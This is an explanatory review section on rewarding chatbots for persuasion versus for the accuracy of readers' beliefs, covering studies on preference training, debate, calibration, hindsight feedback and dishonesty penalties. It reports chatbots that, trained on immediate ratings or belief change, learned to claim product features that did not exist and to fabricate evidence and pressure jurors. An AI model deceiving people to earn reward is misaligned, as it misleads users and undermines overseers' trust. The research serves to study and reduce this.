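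### Preference training that added nothing detectable

Developers can also use persuasion data to change the chatbot itself. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in stages and tested the results on 835 Americans. Each participant read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each one. The model tailored its texts to the reader's profile.

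The training data came from Anthropic's public dataset of arguments and readers' ratings. The model learned to imitate the arguments in the supervised stage, then to favour the more persuasive ones in the preference stage. For the second stage, the researchers paired arguments about the same claim that had shifted readers' views by very different amounts, and treated the one with the larger shift as the winner.

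They trained on these pairs with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the training procedure tries to minimise

(log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

where w is the winning argument, l is the losing one, π gives the probability that the model writes each argument, and π_ref gives the same probability before this stage. The expression is zero when the odds of writing the winner instead of the loser have grown by a factor of exp(1/(2τ)). With τ = 0.5, that factor is about 2.7. Larger values of τ keep the model closer to where it started.

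The supervised stage raised the average shift in agreement from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). After the preference stage, the average shift was 0.185, a further gain of 0.03 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81).

Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this result doesn't rule out an effect of preference training. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. The preference stage could therefore have increased the model's persuasiveness by most of the amount that the supervised stage did, or reduced it.

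Several features of this preference stage might also explain why it failed. Both stages used the same data, so the supervised stage may already have extracted most of the useful information. Each label relied on one reader per argument, so some arguments probably won only because their readers were easier to persuade. The researchers updated the model in much smaller steps during the preference stage, with a learning rate at least ten times lower than any they tried in the supervised stage. They also chose the training settings by asking another language model whether the texts were coherent, not by testing which settings persuaded people.

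The study has other weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. They call this an oversight and say they did not change the plan after collecting the data. The data also violated some assumptions of the planned analysis, because the effect of training depended on people's initial opinions. GPT-4, which had instructions to persuade and the same reader profiles, did no better than a single neutral sentence. That is hard to reconcile with the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's short message in the British study.

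The two studies got opposite results for both methods, but these don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons had different starting points. Imitation helped only in the American study, and learning from relative success helped only in the British one. The Llama models in the British study could already hold a persuasive conversation when told to, so copying successful examples taught them little. The model in the American study had not been trained to write persuasive arguments before the supervised stage, so imitation could teach it the task itself.

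The two studies also used relative success differently. The British researchers trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations and used it to compare new replies for each participant. The American researchers used a smaller dataset to adjust the general behavior of a model that then wrote one text per question. The American result is a reason to doubt that every use of persuasion data will make a chatbot more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about how well a reward model can rank replies.

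### How well the persuasion reward model predicts

The persuasion reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, which shows that its scores predicted persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned people to conversations with or without the reward model, and scores unrelated to persuasion would not have produced this gain. The reward model also worked on new people and on chatbots other than the GPT-4o release that had supplied most of its training data.

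The gain alone doesn't show how accurate the scores were, because it depends equally on how much the candidates' true effects varied. If we simplify each conversation to one choice among 12 candidates, the expected gain is about 1.63 × σ × ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, ρ is the correlation between scores and effects, and 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 standard normal draws. A gain of 2.32 points then means that σ × ρ is about 1.4. The correlation would be 0.47 if the standard deviation was 3 points, and 0.95 if it was 1.5 points.

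The same reward model could also produce the smaller gain for commercial models in the third experiment, where σ × ρ is 0.80/1.87, or about 0.43. The correlation could still be 0.47 if the standard deviation of the candidates' effects was 0.9 points instead of 3. Alternatively, the standard deviation could still be 3 points and the correlation only 0.14. A small gain from selection therefore does not prove that a reward model predicts persuasion poorly.

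Real conversations involved about seven choices, not one. If the gains from these choices add up, each needed to contribute only about 0.33 points. The reward model could then have been much less accurate at any single turn than the simplified calculation suggests and still have produced the same total gain.

The same method could test whether an ordinary preference model also selects more persuasive replies, which these results do not show. Researchers could generate 12 candidate replies at each turn, let a preference model choose for one group of participants, and choose at random for another. If the preference model's choices moved opinions further than the random ones, its scores would predict persuasion to some degree. Based on the precision of the British results, detecting a gain half as large as the persuasion reward model's would take about 2,800 people in each group, far fewer than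 the study recruited. A third group, with the persuasion reward model choosing from the same candidates, would show how much of the achievable gain comes from selecting for approval alone.

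## Rewards based on how accurate the reader's beliefs become

A convincing falsehood can earn a high reward whether a developer rewards approval or belief change. Training for approval made a chatbot's wrong answers on a reading test more convincing, and choosing replies for belief change slightly lowered the share of accurate claims. Developers could instead reward an answer for moving the reader's beliefs closer to the truth. To do this, they need a question with a known answer and a measure of the reader's belief before and after reading.

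Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a city's buses sped up after it began charging drivers, and answer B raises this to 80%. The reader's error is the squared difference between their belief and the truth, which is 1 if the buses sped up and 0 if they didn't.

| | Error at 60% | Error at 80% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
| The claim is false | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |

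A persuasion reward would be 20 points whether the claim is true or false. The accuracy reward is positive if the claim is true and negative if it is false.

The chatbot loses more reward for the false claim than it gains for the true one, so it has a reason to be careful when it isn't sure. If the claim is true with probability q, the expected reward for moving the reader from 60% to 80% is 0.12q − 0.28(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 70%. The expected reward is highest when the reader ends up exactly as confident as the evidence warrants. If q is 75%, for example, moving the reader from 60% to 75% has an expected reward of 0.0225, compared with 0.02 for moving them to 80% and −0.0175 for moving them to 95%.

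Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is proper, but some natural alternatives, such as absolute error, are not. If the developer used absolute error, a chatbot that was 75% sure of a claim would do best by making the reader 100% sure.

### When readers hear both sides

A reward for persuasion could also lead to accurate beliefs if true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test Wen and colleagues also used. Language models that had the full story argued about which of two answers was right, and judges who had not read the story chose an answer.

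In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the other format, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and the judge asked questions. Both formats had a limit of 900 words.

The researchers made the arguments more persuasive with best-of-n selection, usually from 16 candidates. Their preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to pick the argument most likely to persuade the judge. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it was not trained on people's choices, and it worked without access to the story. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

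| Judges | No adviser | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results come from 21 people and only 47 questions. The advantage of debate over a single adviser was clear when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001), but barely significant when they could ask questions themselves (p = 0.048). The squared error of people's stated confidence was also lower after debates.

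Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The effect of selecting for persuasion therefore depended on whether the judge heard the other side. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges, so it's unclear whether people would respond the same way.

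In the debates, the model arguing for the correct answer had an advantage, which grew as the models became more persuasive. With a single adviser, selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

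Debate also needed a way to check evidence. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only confirmed quotations. When the researchers removed the quotations, language-model judges became less accurate in both formats. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They also cite two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.

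### What persuaders do to people's accuracy

Most people who ask a chatbot a question hear from only one adviser. More recent experiments have measured how a single persuader affects the accuracy of real people's answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, covering trivia, misleading puzzles and forecasts of future events.

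Of the 888 people who took the quiz, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. These payments gave people a reason to try hard, which many earlier comparisons with AI lacked.

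A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had its own control group of people working alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the difference from the control group in brackets.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
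| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

A persuasion reward would rank Claude above the human persuaders whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. An accuracy reward would rank it above them when it argued for the right answer but below them when it argued for the wrong one. Across both cases, people who talked to Claude scored about 1.5 percentage points lower on average than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

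Both AI models lowered people's accuracy more by arguing for wrong answers than they raised it by arguing for right ones. People working alone already got 70% of the questions right, so they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. The difference therefore doesn't mean that falsehoods are more persuasive. Claude's arguments for the right answer removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while its arguments for the wrong answer overturned about 22% of their correct answers.

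People also seemed to become more skeptical during the quiz. Their likelihood of following Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for a wrong answer, but did not clearly fall when it argued for the right one. Human persuaders lost no influence in either case. But Claude was wrong unusually often in this experiment. Someone whose chatbot misleads them once in 50 questions would have much less chance to learn when to doubt it.

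Liu and colleagues link a small part of Claude's lead to its use of words that express extreme certainty, such as "completely". This is only a correlation, and the experiment on hedged, neutral and emphatic answers showed no clear benefit from emphatic wording.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to show readers how confident they should be in its claims. They call a chatbot linguistically calibrated if its answers lead readers to make calibrated forecasts. For example, 70% of the claims that readers consider 70% likely should turn out to be true.

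The training started from Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and had two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another language model combined them into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the combined paragraph would express high confidence in the first band and mention the second as a possibility. Llama then learned to write paragraphs like the combined ones.

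The second stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers turned a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the topic. After the chatbot wrote the paragraph, a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. One small language model listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gave each a probability. The chatbot's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus penalties for drifting too far from the first-stage model and for probabilities that did not add up to 100%.

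Another proper scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. Moving a reader from 60% to 80% belief in a true claim raises this reward by 0.29. If the claim is false, the same change lowers the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 20% and lowers the reward by 0.69. This rule penalizes extreme errors more than squared error does, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero.

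Training used only simulated readers, but Band and colleagues also tested the finished chatbot on people. They compared it with a version of Llama they had trained only to give correct answers. People who read the calibrated chatbot's paragraphs chose the correct answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the other version. The average gap between readers' confidence and their accuracy was much smaller with the calibrated chatbot, at 0.116 compared with 0.404.

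A gap of 0.404 at 59.6% accuracy suggests that readers of the other version were almost always certain of their answers. If someone is always certain but right only 60% of the time, their average squared error is 0.40. If they say "60%" every time, the error falls to 0.24, although they know no more than before. An accuracy reward can therefore improve readers' beliefs even when the chatbot offers no new facts.

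The readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, so the test measured what the text conveyed more than what people believed. Many of the chatbot's statements of confidence were also simple percentages, which are easy to turn into a forecast, whereas readers might interpret phrases like "I'm fairly sure" in different ways.

The training still worked to some extent on a new task, writing short biographies. In an automated test on biographies of 500 people, 47% of the calibrated chatbot's claims were correct, compared with 40% for the version trained only for correctness. The calibrated chatbot's confidence was also closer to its accuracy. But Band and colleagues think its claims were more often correct partly because they were less precise. A chatbot can avoid errors by saying someone was born "in the 20th century", so a developer also has to reward it for answering the questions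 readers care about.

A calibrated chatbot might do badly on the other two rewards. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, and hedged answers also changed people's beliefs less. A developer who added an accuracy reward to an ordinary preference score would have to make it strong enough to outweigh the penalty for hedging.

### Waiting for the consequences

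Asking for ratings later is another way to make them depend more on the truth. Someone may be pleased with a chatbot's advice about which television to buy, then be disappointed when the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees simulated consequences before giving feedback.

In their main setting, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products. It could see a table of features that the customer could not. The training data came from the following steps:

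1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products.
2. The customer decided which product to buy, if any.
3. A language model simulated the outcome and told the customer, for example, that the television did not have 8K resolution.
4. The customer compared this experience with another one and chose the better service.

The researchers then trained the chatbot to provide the kind of service customers preferred. For comparison, they trained another version on choices the simulated customers made before learning the outcome. They call this version RLHF, although its feedback also came from a language model.

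Without hindsight, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value they got from their purchases fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight, satisfaction and value rose together, because a false claim led to a disappointing purchase and a worse rating.

The hindsight method can work with imperfect simulated outcomes because the simulation doesn't use the conversation. The chatbot therefore can't improve its rating by lying about the product. When customers rate a chatbot immediately, they have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic.

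Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

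| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given right after a conversation were almost the same for both chatbots, although one was much more useful, so they couldn't distinguish the chatbot that misled people from the one that didn't. This result is strong evidence about the two finished chatbots, but not about how well real people's feedback would work in training.

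Hindsight ratings reward accurate beliefs only indirectly. A customer who buys a suitable television for the wrong reasons will be satisfied, and a false statement that never affects a decision won't lower the rating. The method works best when consequences are quick and clear. A road charge could take years to affect traffic, and many other things would change in the meantime.

### Penalising dishonest persuasion

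Developers may still want a chatbot to be persuasive, for example when it negotiates a price or encourages someone to exercise. They could reward the chatbot for changing people's beliefs but penalise it for doing so dishonestly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

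The models played prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. After each of the prosecutor's three arguments, another language model playing the juror stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. When the juror's belief started at 10%, the smaller model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The larger model's average went from 37 to 86. But the prosecutors also fabricated more claims, going from about one per case to more than six. They misrepresented real evidence more often, and pressured the juror with statements such as "I urge you to update your belief".

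The researchers labelled 8,800 transcripts using a list of 42 strategies and measured how strongly each strategy was associated with belief change, adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief had some of the strongest associations, but honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger changes. The reward did not favour honest strategies over dishonest ones, so the models could learn whichever were easiest to find.

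These associations might differ for human jurors. Moore and colleagues found that simply repeating a claim could sway ordinary simulated readers, so pressure might work better on simulations than on people. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no evidence that false claims persuaded people more than true ones did.

The most successful remedy combined three changes. The researchers gave the prosecutor definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies. They then trained it to imitate 614 honest transcripts from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable strategy in a transcript. Adding another type of unacceptable strategy was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points.

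The combination reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per case by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Both models still became more persuasive, but less so than when trained for belief change alone. Their average belief shift grew by 31% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132%.

Without the penalty, instructions and honest examples reduced dishonesty at first, but the models returned to it as training rewarded them for changing the juror's belief. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them almost perfect at this, but they used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

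The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted claims, possibly because it counted each type of strategy only once per case. After one fabricated claim, the prosecutor could add others without losing any more reward. A penalty for every false claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not test one.

Even a perfect penalty would not make this an accuracy reward. A prosecutor could use only real evidence and still persuade a juror to convict an innocent person by leaving out the evidence that helps the defence. The penalty would not apply, because it depends on how the prosecutor argues, but the squared error would be high because the juror ends up believing something false.

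### Questions with no agreed answer

Accuracy rewards require questions with verifiable answers, so they cannot be used for questions such as whether a city should charge drivers. Liu and colleagues could measure the harm from misleading arguments only because their quiz questions had verifiable answers. Band and colleagues removed subjective claims before they scored the biographies.

A developer could use the majority view or the judgment of an expert panel as the answer key, but the reward would then measure agreement with that group. If the key were the local majority view, someone who moved from opposing the charge to supporting it would become more "accurate" in a city where most people supported it and less "accurate" in one where most people opposed it.

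A more defensible reward would score only the factual beliefs that people use to form an opinion, such as whether buses sped up. But the developer would still have to choose which facts to ask about. That choice would affect whether a chatbot is rewarded for teaching people about the charge's benefits, such as faster buses, or its drawbacks, such as its effect on low-paid drivers. If the developer asked only about bus speeds, answer B could leave out every argument against the charge, raise support by 8 points, and still get a perfect score.
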